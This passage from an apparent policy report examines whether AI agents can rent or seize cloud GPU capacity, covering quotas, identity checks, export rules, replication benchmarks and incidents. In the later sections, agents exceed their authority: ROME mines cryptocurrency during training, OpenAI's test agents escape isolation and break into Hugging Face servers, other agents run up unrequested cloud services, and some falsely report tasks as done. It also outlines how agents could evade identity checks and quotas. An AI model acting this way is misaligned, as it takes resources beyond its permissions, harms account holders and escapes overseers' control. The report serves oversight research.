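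Booking ahead removes much of the uncertainty about getting capacity, but the agent has to choose a date, pay for the whole period and have the right quota. The provider also learns the size of the order before the job starts.

### Which jobs survive an interruption

Azure draws spot machines from a separate pool, so a machine can be available at full price while the spot pool is empty. When Azure reclaims a spot machine, the customer has 30 seconds to notice and shut down, compared with two minutes at AWS.

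How much this matters depends on whether the machines work together. If a provider takes back each machine with probability *p* on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* machines last the day is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The rate at which servers are lost varies by machine and by week. At an illustrative 5% a day, one server has a 70% chance of lasting a week, and 19 servers have only a 38% chance of all lasting a day.

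A renter with 19 servers loses one on an average day. If each server runs its own copies of a model, this is a nuisance, because output falls by at most a nineteenth. Searching many files for software flaws can be split across independent servers, and so can the long first stage of factoring.

Linked training is more fragile, because losing one server stops the other eighteen. If the job saves its progress every half hour, an interruption loses about fifteen minutes of work plus the time to restart, which is tolerable if a replacement is available. But providers take spot machines back when other customers want them, which is when replacements are hard to find. The provider may also reclaim several machines at once, so the assumption that interruptions are independent fails.

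Fine-tuning on a single server falls in between. A job of an hour or less will probably finish before anybody wants the machine back, and a longer one can resume once the renter finds another server.

### Three test orders

The table applies all this to three orders, priced at $2.74 per GPU-hour for whole eight-GPU servers. Each cell gives the limit most likely to stop the order. The entries are inferences from the published rules, since nobody seems to have tested them by placing the orders.

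| Order | Servers | Cost | New hyperscaler account | Account with ample GPU quota | Neoclouds and marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs for a week | 1 | $3,700 | Quota | Neither, usually | Neither |
| 150 GPUs for a day | 19 | $10,000 | Quota | Supply | Supply if linked, account limits if not |
| 3,650 GPUs for an hour | 457 | $10,000 | Quota, then supply | Supply | Supply |

An agent can rent **one server for a week**. A hyperscaler may refuse a new customer or take two days to decide, but the agent can go to a neocloud instead, and a two-day delay hardly matters for a week-long job. One server is enough to run a trillion-parameter open-weight model or to fine-tune a smaller one many times.

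Renting **150 GPUs for a day** is harder. At AWS, that takes 19 servers and 3,648 vCPUs of quota, and a new account asking for that much would almost certainly face a human reviewer. An established AI company might already have the quota but find no machines available. Among the neoclouds, the order would cost $416 an hour, five times Runpod's 2025 limit for new accounts, so the agent would need a higher limit or several sellers. Splitting the order between sellers works for running separate copies of a model, but not for training one from scratch. Scarcity therefore mostly blocks the less worrying use, because $10,000 of training from scratch produces a weak model.

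Renting **3,650 GPUs for an hour** is close to impossible for an ordinary customer. Amazon's short reservations let one organisation hold up to 2,048 GPUs, and Azure allows 100 machines (800 GPUs) in a single linked group. Most of the newer neoclouds would have needed more than a third of all the GPUs they had in 2024 to fill the order.

An agent that fails to place this last order can still get the same GPU-hours by renting 22 GPUs for a week. The job would take longer, which matters to the agent only if somebody might stop it.

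### Quotas as a safety measure

Providers set quotas to protect themselves and their customers from large bills and to ration scarce machines. Microsoft says its quotas exist "to prevent budget overruns due to fraud and to honor Azure capacity constraints". Elsewhere it says the 20-core default exists "for security", to prevent large deployments. None of the three companies presents quotas as a defence against dangerous AI, but quotas do slow one kind of burst. An agent limited to eight GPUs needs 19 days to use the GPU-hours it planned to use in one, which gives an operator or a provider 18 more days to notice.

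Quotas apply to individual accounts, or on Azure to subscriptions, so they don't limit what one customer does across several of them. An agent using a company's account can also use the company's quota. If an AI start-up has quota for 50 GPU servers and normally runs 30, an agent with the right permissions can start another 20 without asking anybody. The accounts where an agent is most likely to be working often have the most unused quota.

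A quota also limits how much a customer runs at once, not its total use over time. Eight H100s running for a year would reach 10²³ operations, the EU's lowest threshold, without exceeding an eight-GPU limit. Amazon's quotas don't track computing power very closely, because they count vCPUs. Its eight-B200 server has the same 192 vCPUs as its eight-H100 server but is more than twice as fast.

*Cloud shadows*, an October 2025 Microsoft security post by Pranavahebbar, describes intruders who hijacked Azure accounts and asked support for more quota. It advises customers to "treat quota as a credit limit". A low quota limits what an intruder can rent, as a credit limit caps the damage from a stolen card, and a customer who never uses much capacity doesn't need a large quota. The post also recommends alerts for quota use that is large, fast or spread over several regions, whether or not the use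 turns out to be legitimate.

A company that gives an agent access to its cloud account can limit the risk by keeping its GPU quota close to what the work requires and stopping the agent from raising it. Amazon makes this fairly easy, because requesting an increase from the command line takes a permission that the company can withhold. In Azure's machine-learning service, a company can set a lower limit for one workspace, and changing that limit takes permissions over the whole subscription. On Azure more generally, the Contributor role is enough to request more quota. It is also a common role for anyone who needs to create machines, and an agent that has it can both create machines at the company's expense and request quota for more.

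## Identity checks, payment and the law: who counts as the customer

When someone opens an account, most cloud companies ask for enough information to collect payment and discourage fraud. They rarely ask for proof of identity, and no law in the United States or the European Union appears to require them to do so for an ordinary customer.

### What a provider learns at sign-up

A new AWS customer gives an email address, a name, a postal address, a phone number and a payment card. Amazon sends a code to the phone and tests the card with a small temporary charge. It can also see information the customer didn't enter, such as details of the device and the IP address, which gives a rough location. A card from Ohio, a phone number from Estonia and a connection through a data centre would look odd together. Amazon sometimes asks customers it has doubts about for a document such as a utility bill.

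These details are weak evidence of identity. The phone code proves only that the customer can read messages sent to that number. The card is better evidence because a bank normally identifies the holder before issuing it. But the cloud company sees only the card details and the bank's approval, so a thief with a stolen card number may look the same as the cardholder.

In a full know-your-customer (KYC) check, a bank asks for a government identity document, often compares the photograph with a live picture of the applicant, and looks for the name on sanctions lists. If the customer is a company, the bank also finds out who ultimately owns it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the version that researchers have proposed for cloud customers, which would cover a company's owners, key staff and stated purpose for the computing power.

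Which identity checks a provider requires matters most to an agent with no operator. Such an agent can create an email address in seconds and rent a phone number for a few dollars, but matching a live face to a passport is harder. The UK's AI Security Institute tested agents on know-your-customer (KYC) checks in 2025 and found that they struggled, though those models are now well out of date.

### Three sellers and their terms

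AWS bills most customers after use and does not take cryptocurrency directly. Its customer agreement makes the account holder responsible for nearly everything that happens in the account, including activity the holder never authorised. If a company's agent rents 60 machines that nobody asked for, the company still owes Amazon for them.

Runpod, which rents out GPUs for prepaid credit, accepted cards and cryptocurrency in 2025. It processed cryptocurrency payments through an exchange, Crypto.com, and advised customers to complete the exchange's KYC check first. Under this arrangement, the exchange rather than Runpod holds a copy of the customer's passport.

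Marketplaces ask renters for the least identifying information. Vast.ai accepted cards and cryptocurrency in 2025. On Akash, a marketplace that records its rentals on a blockchain, a renter could connect a cryptocurrency wallet, put down a deposit and start a machine without opening an ordinary account, and the host saw the wallet address but not the renter's name.

Cryptocurrency is less anonymous than its reputation suggests, because most payments are recorded on a public ledger and the large exchanges have to identify their customers. Investigators can often trace the money back to an exchange and ask it who owns the account. This fails if the agent itself earned the cryptocurrency, or received it from someone who also avoided the exchanges.

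Prepayment also removes a seller's main commercial reason to ask who the customer is, because nobody can leave a bill unpaid. The sellers with the loosest limits for new customers therefore tend to have the least reason to check identities.

### What the checks do to each kind of purchase

In the earlier example, a company lets an agent spend $500 on fine-tuning. If the agent stays within its instructions, the company is the customer, and the provider's records correctly list it as such.

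If the agent rents 60 machines instead of one, the customer records look just as legitimate. The company passed whatever check the provider required when it opened the account, perhaps years ago, and the agent is using that approved account. Even a stricter check at sign-up, with passports and a register of owners, would not have helped.

Only an agent with no accountable operator has to go through the identity check itself. If the agent pays a person to open the account, any know-your-customer (KYC) scheme will find it hard to catch, because the person, passport and card are all real. Banks have the same problem with money mules, people who let criminals use their accounts for a fee. A check won't necessarily stop the mule, but it gives investigators someone to question afterwards.

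### Owning an account and approving a purchase

Even a perfect identity check would prove only that a real person owns the account, not that this person approved a particular rental.

Cloud providers' logs give limited help because they record only which credential (a password, key or digital role) issued each command. If a company gives its agent a separate credential, the log shows that the agent placed the order, but if the agent uses an engineer's credential, the order looks like the engineer's. The log doesn't show whether anyone agreed to the order in either case.

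Card security checks don't solve this problem either. European banks must generally confirm an online card payment with two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone, and link the confirmation to the amount. But a cloud company stores the card and charges it later, so the cardholder confirms once, when adding the card, and isn't asked again when the account rents 60 machines months later.

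Payment companies have begun to work on this problem because they expect agents to make many purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user digitally sign a "mandate". The mandate covers the exact purchase if the user is present, and otherwise sets conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. If a mandate allowed one server and $500, a provider that checked it would have grounds to refuse an order for 60 servers. Broad conditions would offer less protection, and a busy engineer may well sign them. The signing key also has to be kept where the agent can't use it.

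Coinbase's x402, also from 2025, instead lets an agent pay a website without an account. The website replies to a request with a price, the agent attaches a payment in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and the website delivers the service. The seller learns the wallet address and the amount, so finding a responsible person depends on who runs the wallet. A company that hosts wallets may have identified the owner, but an agent can also generate its own wallet, and then there may be no record of an owner anywhere.

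The two 2026 services described earlier differ in how much they help identify the customer. AWS's payment preview has spending controls, which suggests that an account holder decided how much the agent could spend, but not that they approved a specific rental. io.net promises to spare agents the onboarding and procurement steps, where a seller usually asks who is buying and a manager asks why.

### The American proposal to identify cloud customers

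Since 2021, the US government has been trying to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule the Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024, would have made US providers verify the identity of foreign persons with an interest in an account. The department also wanted the providers' foreign resellers to do this, since a customer could otherwise avoid the check by buying through a reseller.

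Only part of the proposal concerned AI. The Department of Commerce traced the identity checks to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) confirms that the proposal was based on both orders and that the public comment period closed on 29 April 2024.

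Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. This undercut the proposal's AI reporting requirements but left the 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finalize the identity checks. It does not appear to have done so, since a tracker of federal rules still showed no final version in February 2026. The checks never took effect, although Ansari writes that the 2023 order "imposed" them on cloud companies.

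If the rule had taken effect, it would have covered small purchases, because the duty to identify foreign customers did not depend on how much they spent. A foreign customer paying $10,000 for a short rental would have needed to prove who they were. An American company's agent would have gone unnoticed, and an agent with no operator quite possibly would have too, because it could claim to be an American customer and would only have to pass the provider's check of that claim.

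### Controls on remote access to chips

Since then American policy has focused on the home country of a customer's parent company. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years it did not stop Chinese companies from renting them in other countries. Wiley Rein, a law firm, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014.

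A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop customers from avoiding chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule applies to anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

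"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To get this figure for a chip, multiply its rated speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 that is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The order for 152 H100s comes to about a fifth of it.

The threshold measures capacity, regardless of how long it is rented. For $10,000, a customer could do the same amount of computing by renting 760 H100s for almost five hours, which would reach the threshold, or 152 for a day, which would stay far below it. The threshold also appears to apply to all such customers of a data centre together, and Morrison Foerster note that data centres that share work over a network can be counted together. An operator with several Chinese customers may therefore have to ask even a small one who owns it. But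 the question is about the parent company, so the operator would not learn from a truthful answer whether an agent placed the order.

Congress has been considering a broader measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for remote access itself. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025), announcing the Senate version, argued that existing law gave the export bureau no authority to do this. The November rule avoids that problem by licensing the movement of the chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as Latham & Watkins (2026) reported, and was still pending when FDD Action, an advocacy group, endorsed it on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

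The bill targets foreign users of controlled technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). Commerce's regulations under the bill would determine whether it affects a $10,000 rental.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026. A small burst of computing could prompt such a report only if the provider noticed it and thought a foreign adversary was responsible.

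One American rule already requires KYC checks on people who rent chips, but it applies to chips sold to China. Under conditions published in January (Federal Register, 2026), a buyer in China or Macau must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

### Rules outside the United States

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates those who develop, sell or use AI systems, not companies that only rent out GPUs. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies to protect their systems and report serious incidents, but not to verify who their customers are. Britain relies on voluntary arrangements for testing advanced models, and it too appears to have no general duty to identify people who rent GPUs.

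China and India go much further, for reasons that have little to do with runaway AI. China's Cybersecurity Law has required real-name registration for many network services since 2017, and Alibaba Cloud asks customers to register this way before they can use servers in mainland China. In India, the government's computer emergency response team issued directions in April 2022 that require cloud companies to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, along with their reasons for renting. The companies must keep these records for at least five years. When Indian customers sign up, Amazon asks for the account's purpose, the type of owner and a document such as a passport.

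The table applies each measure to the order for 152 H100s for one day.

| Measure | Status | Customers it covers | Would it cover the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 identity proposal | Apparently never finalised | Foreign holders of US cloud accounts | Yes, if the customer is foreign |
| November 2026 chip rule | In force | Companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau and other embargoed countries | Not on its own |
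| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House; pending in June 2026 | Foreign users of controlled chips | Depends on later regulations |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced June 2026 | Suspected foreign adversaries | Only if the provider chooses to report it |
| China's real-name rules | In force | Customers using mainland servers | Yes |
| India's 2022 directions | In force | Customers in India | Yes |

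None of these rules would cover an American or European company whose agent overspends on domestic servers. The Chinese and Indian rules also don't address who approved an order.

### How widely providers should check

Most proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in AI apply only to very large customers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A $10,000 short-term rental buys about 1/19,000 of that computation.

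According to Heim and colleagues, the main reason for such a narrow scope is that checking only the companies at the frontier of AI keeps the burden small for everyone else, and the few customers affected already have lawyers and long contracts. They also point out that governments regularly use private firms to carry out checks. Airlines verify passengers and can refuse to let them board, and banks identify customers to prevent money laundering.

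Privacy is another reason not to run full identity checks on every customer. A company that collects copies of passports has to store them or pay someone else to, and thieves want them. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that intruders might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from one of its contractors. Running full checks on every student who rents a GPU for an afternoon would create many more such collections.

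A check that begins at tens of millions of dollars misses short rentals, which include the cheapest routes to a dangerous capability. A single server can run a trillion-parameter model, and fine-tuning can cost less than a restaurant meal. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. That would catch a large customer who builds up slowly, but 3,650 GPU-hours would amount to less than 1% of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

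Supporters of wider checks can also argue that the checks are affordable. Stripe charged $1.50 per document check in 2025, which is trivial beside a $10,000 order, and Amazon's process in India shows that a hyperscaler can ask ordinary customers for documents.

Wider checks also have problems. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that the proposed rule would be ineffective. Ansari considers KYC straightforward at a single provider but much harder across several, because a customer refused by one can split the work among others or go to another country. An agent that needs only one server has to find only one provider that doesn't check identity. When India issued its directions, several VPN companies removed their servers from the country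 rather than collect the data.

A compromise would be to check customers when they first request a certain number of GPUs. Hyperscalers could do this when new customers apply for GPU quota, which they already have to do. The threshold is hard to choose, because 100 GPUs would miss the server that runs a trillion-parameter model, while eight would include that server but also require checks on many researchers and start-ups.

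The best argument for an identity check at eight GPUs is that it would make renting harder for an agent without an operator and give investigators a name. It would not stop the company agent that orders 60 machines. To prevent that, a provider could ask the account's owner to confirm any order far larger than usual, on a device the agent can't reach. This requires no passport and creates no new store of documents. Companies whose software adds servers automatically would need to set a higher limit in advance to avoid interruptions, and the confirmation would fail if the agent could read the owner's messages.

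### Getting in without signing up

Identity checks apply only to customers, and an agent might break into a provider instead. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* describes a 2026 post by Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. He wrote that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that the next agents to go rogue successfully will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to improve their security substantially and asked companies with strong security models to help them.

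His warning concerns theft and has no direct bearing on whether neoclouds should ask for passports, but the worry about neoclouds' security is well founded. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, tested 25 providers between April and July and found basic mistakes at some of them, including ones that let a customer see other customers' data or escape from a virtual machine into the server beneath it. In one case they ran commands on one account from another, though they owned both and the provider later fixed the fault.

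Such a flaw would also weaken the provider's identity checks. An agent could rent one cheap machine under a false name, break into a neighbouring customer's account and use GPUs registered to that customer, who had passed every check.

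## Whether AI agents can obtain computing power, and whether they have

An agent gets computing power, by renting it or breaking into a machine, only if it has the skill and tries. Researchers measure **ability** by telling an agent to obtain a machine and counting how often it succeeds. **Inclination** is whether an agent does this without being told to. Most evidence on inclination comes from incidents that companies and users have reported.

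The premise that an agent can make the purchase is only about ability. How often the problem would come up also depends on inclination, because a very able agent that follows its instructions won't rent 60 machines when its operator asked for one. But a person can tell an agent to rent whatever it can afford and then leave it to run, so evidence that models rarely do this unprompted is only partly reassuring.

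### Tests of ability

In April 2025 a British government body published a set of tests for this, the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*. The tests concern a larger feat than renting, which is whether an agent could copy itself across the internet without help. The researchers worked backwards from that outcome to four things the agent would have to do:

- get a copy of its own parameters;
- get money or machines;
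- install the copy on those machines;
- keep it running there while people try to regain control.

They then wrote 20 families of tasks to cover these steps. The Institute's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

The researchers simulated outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors where they could. In one task the agent signed up for an AWS account, entering simulated codes from an email and a text message. In another it had to get past a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check with a fake identity card and a matching selfie. Other tasks involved sending a bitcoin payment or persuading simulated people to hand over money.

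The Institute tested seven leading models. The best had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. That is a generous way to score. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰,

which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 6.7%. A model that fails fourteen times out of fifteen would still reach the mark. How much this matters depends on what a failure costs. An agent that fills in a sign-up form wrongly can usually try again for nothing, but one that sets up 19 GPU servers wrongly pays about $416 an hour until it notices.

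The models were good at most of what a short rental requires, including navigating cloud companies' websites, choosing a machine of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency. All of them failed the KYC check, often because they tried to draw an identity card with simple graphics code. The Institute expected models to get better at this quickly, because better image generators had come out after it ran the test.

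The models also struggled to set up copies of themselves that would keep running, and to get their own parameters past realistic security. A burst rental requires less. An agent that wants to run an open-weight model for a weekend can download one, so it doesn't have to steal any parameters or keep the machines for months. It still has to install software on them and get a job running.

RepliBench scores could be too low or too high. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, or reported finishing a task without having done anything. Those failures are weak evidence of what the models could do. Scores could also be too high because a simulated seller may have no fraud team and never run out of GPUs. The Institute concludes only that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own, and that a model that can do them all might still fail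 in practice.

Eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave newer results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still better at getting money and machines than at installing themselves and keeping access. The Institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

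It does not seem to have published newer RepliBench scores, and the models behind the existing scores are more than a year old. Models can get much better at a task with several steps in a year. Suppose an agent has to find a seller, open an account, order the machines, install the software and run the job. If it gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes all five with probability *q*⁵.

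| Success at each step | Success at all five |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

These figures are illustrative, and an agent that can retry a failed step will do better. But raising the success rate of each step from 60% to 90% makes the whole purchase more than seven times as likely to succeed, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what agents can buy at the end of 2026.

### Alibaba's mining agent

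The Trends Report found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted. In the same month, researchers at Alibaba described an agent that had taken computing power without permission during training. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mostly about how they built ROME, a model for programming and other work with software tools. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which ROME ran code on Alibaba's cloud machines while attempting tasks.

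During training, ROME diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining and opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. It had not been asked to do either, and neither was needed for its tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the alerts kept returning, and their timing matched episodes in the training logs in which ROME was running code.

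ROME mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that Alibaba had already set aside for training, so it didn't rent anything and no seller had to approve an order. For the same reason, the bill for those machines would probably have looked normal. Network traffic revealed the mining.

The paper does not give the number of GPUs used, the length of the mining or the amount of money it made, if any, so it is hard to tell whether ROME was pursuing money in any sustained way or happened to run a familiar sequence of commands while trying things out. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, but the mining did not help with the assigned tasks, and they don't identify another goal that it served. The case is good evidence that training can produce unrequested use of computing power, but weak evidence about how often this happens or how purposeful it is.

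### The $6,531 Amazon bill

A case from May 2026 on DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running the kind of equipment that connects the internet's networks, is much closer to a burst rental. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, reproduces the agent's first message, which asked the administrators to register it. The agent said its user wanted an index of the network and had supplied an Amazon key that would expire the following week.

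Most computers on DN42 are small, and members thought a server costing $5 a month could have done the scan. The agent instead chose five large Amazon Web Services (AWS) machines, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It added load balancers, which spread traffic between machines, and sought spare capacity in case something failed. The operator noticed about a day later, when charges appeared on their card, and shut the agent down. The bill was $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

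The rent for five machines explains very little of that bill. AWS describes the type the agent chose, the m8g.12xlarge, as a general-purpose machine with 48 virtual CPUs, so the planned fleet had no GPUs. A closely related machine costs $2.77 an hour, according to Holori's *AWS m8gd.12xlarge Price*, and the previous generation costs $1.96, according to Holori's *AWS m7g.12xlarge Price*. Five machines for a day therefore cost between

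5 × 24 × $1.96 ≈ $235 and 5 × 24 × $2.77 ≈ $332,

or about 4% to 5% of the total.

The operator later gave a different explanation, which was that the agent had described its fleet in a template, a file that lists everything AWS should create, and had deployed it repeatedly. Each deployment could create another full set of machines and load balancers. If the whole bill came from a full day of machine rent, about 20 to 28 sets, or 100 to 140 machines, must have been running. The true number was probably lower, because the other services cost money too. Data charges may also have contributed, since AWS charges for outgoing traffic and Lan Tian's post has a section about wasting the agent's.

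Five of these machines need 240 virtual CPUs, but a new AWS account normally starts with a limit of five virtual CPUs. If the fleet ran as described, the account must already have had a far higher limit or obtained one quickly.

Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, notes that much of the story depends on personal accounts. The original messages require a sign-in or are missing from the public archive, so the remaining sources are Lan Tian's write-up and the operator's statements. The email that reported the bill also asked for cryptocurrency donations, which gave the operator a reason to exaggerate. One DN42 member had suspected a scam from the agent's first message. The case is plausible and detailed, but the exact sum may not be reliable.

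The operator had given the agent access to AWS and a job that required a machine. Nobody appears to have told the agent how many machines to use or how large they should be. It then overestimated the job and repeated an expensive step, mistakes that don't require any desire for computing power. A spending limit or a rule that stops the account from starting large machines would be a sensible defence against this kind of mistake.

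At the October price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, $6,531 would rent 99 H100s for a day. An agent using an account with enough GPU quota could therefore make a burst-sized purchase by accident. The only harm would probably be the bill, because GPUs running copies of an unnecessary job don't give the agent a dangerous capability.

InfoQ discusses this case alongside a $14,000 Amazon bill that a three-person agency received for a single day. Attackers had stolen the agency's keys and used them to run Claude models. No AI agent acquired the computing power in the agency's case, though the two bills might look similar to the person paying them.

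### Services nobody asked for

Another agent went further beyond its job, but the public account is much less detailed. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. It fixed the problem and also signed him up for Amazon services he hadn't requested, according to Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*. Posta wasn't sure what else it had changed.

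Smith doesn't name the services or their cost, or say how Posta found out or how long that took. It is also unclear whether the agent opened a new AWS account or added services to Posta's existing one. A new account would mean that the agent had passed the sign-up checks, presumably with Posta's details. Smith tells the story in an article about a Solo.io product for supervising agents, so the company had a commercial reason to publicise it.

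Agents can also use too many resources without deciding to buy anything. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with live agents and trying to make them fail. The failures they recorded included uncontrolled resource use. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. If an agent wrongly reported releasing the machines in a rented cluster, the charges would continue, and the operator might have no reason to check.

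### OpenAI's agents and other people's machines

The agents in the most serious incident got nearly all their extra machines by breaking into them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and meant to keep the test environment isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the environment on 8 July and started looking for the answers to their tests.

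Some of them inferred that the answers might be on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. They used login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

The agents also used the cloud company Modal without paying. One of Modal's customers had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code in it, according to a company statement in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). An agent took control of that customer's container, a walled-off space for running software, and worked on the Hugging Face intrusion from there. Modal's own platform remained secure.

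OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at the company. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were involved between 7 and 13 July. The agents left each other messages on an internal system that OpenAI had set up for downloading software.

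This incident is stronger evidence of ability than any RepliBench score. The agents ran their own programs on strangers' servers, controlled them remotely and spread to new ones, all against real defences. A year earlier, models had been weak at roughly this kind of work. An agent that can do it can surely install a model on a machine it has paid for. The incident doesn't show whether the agents could have opened an account and passed an identity check, because they didn't need to.

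The agents used other people's servers to try to score well on a test, though nobody had told them to acquire machines. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board. The risk seems greatest when an agent is stuck and has plenty of time left. If such an agent had also had a payment card, it might have tried renting more computing power.

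Training had encouraged this. In earlier tasks, the research model had sometimes succeeded by accessing parts of its environment that it wasn't supposed to use, and the reward it received made it more likely to do so again.

An agent's inclination also depends on its instructions and the software around it. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into computer systems while taking the same test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. However, OpenAI was testing its own models and had an interest in the result. The result also offers little reassurance about agents without an operator, because whoever sets up an open-weight model on a rented server writes its instructions and need not include any restrictions.

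On 19 July, agents in another test run got into OpenAI's own cloud systems and created load balancers. This was the closest the incident came to an unauthorised order. Like the DN42 agent, these agents added new resources to their operator's cloud account, but nobody had given them access to it.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, the company found that agents had taken over the software-download system. It repaired what it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received its next alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the following day.

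Eleven days passed between the escape and the alert that started OpenAI's response, but a $10,000 rental of 152 GPUs lasts one day. The June alert is more worrying for anyone trying to catch such a rental, because the monitoring worked and the people who read the alert didn't see a reason to stop the agents.

### Overspending operators and missing owners

The table sets out the four incidents by whose resources the agent used and how people found out.

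| Case | Whose account or machines | Told to get computing power? | What it obtained | How people noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Alibaba's training servers | No | GPU time for mining; amount not published | Firewall alerts | Not published |
| DN42 agent | Its operator's AWS account | Had AWS access for a scan; no known size limit | Processor machines and other services; $6,531 before the reduction | Card charges | About a day |
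| Posta's agent | Apparently Posta's own | No | Unspecified AWS services | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, other account holders and OpenAI | No | Code running on 41 servers and in a customer's container | Hugging Face's own response; an OpenAI security alert | From the escape, 8 days to Hugging Face's disclosure and 11 to OpenAI's alert |

The best-documented way for an agent to buy computing power is by overspending on an operator's account. It is close to settled that an agent with access to such an account can buy computing power. The DN42 agent apparently managed to order machines even though its judgement was poor enough to rent a fleet for a $5 job.

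In none of the four cases did an agent without an operator pay for a large burst of GPU use, and neither of the two agents that ordered cloud services is known to have rented a GPU. But reported cases are a skewed sample. The DN42 case came to light because somebody received a bill and complained. An agent that paid a marketplace in advance with its own cryptocurrency would give nobody a reason to complain, so such a purchase could go unreported.

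There are also reasons to think that AI agents still rarely rent computing power. An agent skilled enough to find its own money and get around identity checks may be able to take machines without paying, as OpenAI's agents did. Agents can also copy themselves to other computers without renting them, as Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, showed with tests in May 2026.

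Researchers could directly test much of what remains uncertain. They could give an agent $500 in a prepaid wallet, ask it to rent a GPU server from a real company and run a model on it, and record where it got stuck. With the consent of several companies, they could repeat the test at each one and vary how much identification it required. When the AI Security Institute released RepliBench, it named realistic tests of the whole process as a direction for future work, and warned that the complexity of real systems would make such tests hard to build.

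## What cryptomining cases teach about detecting sudden rentals
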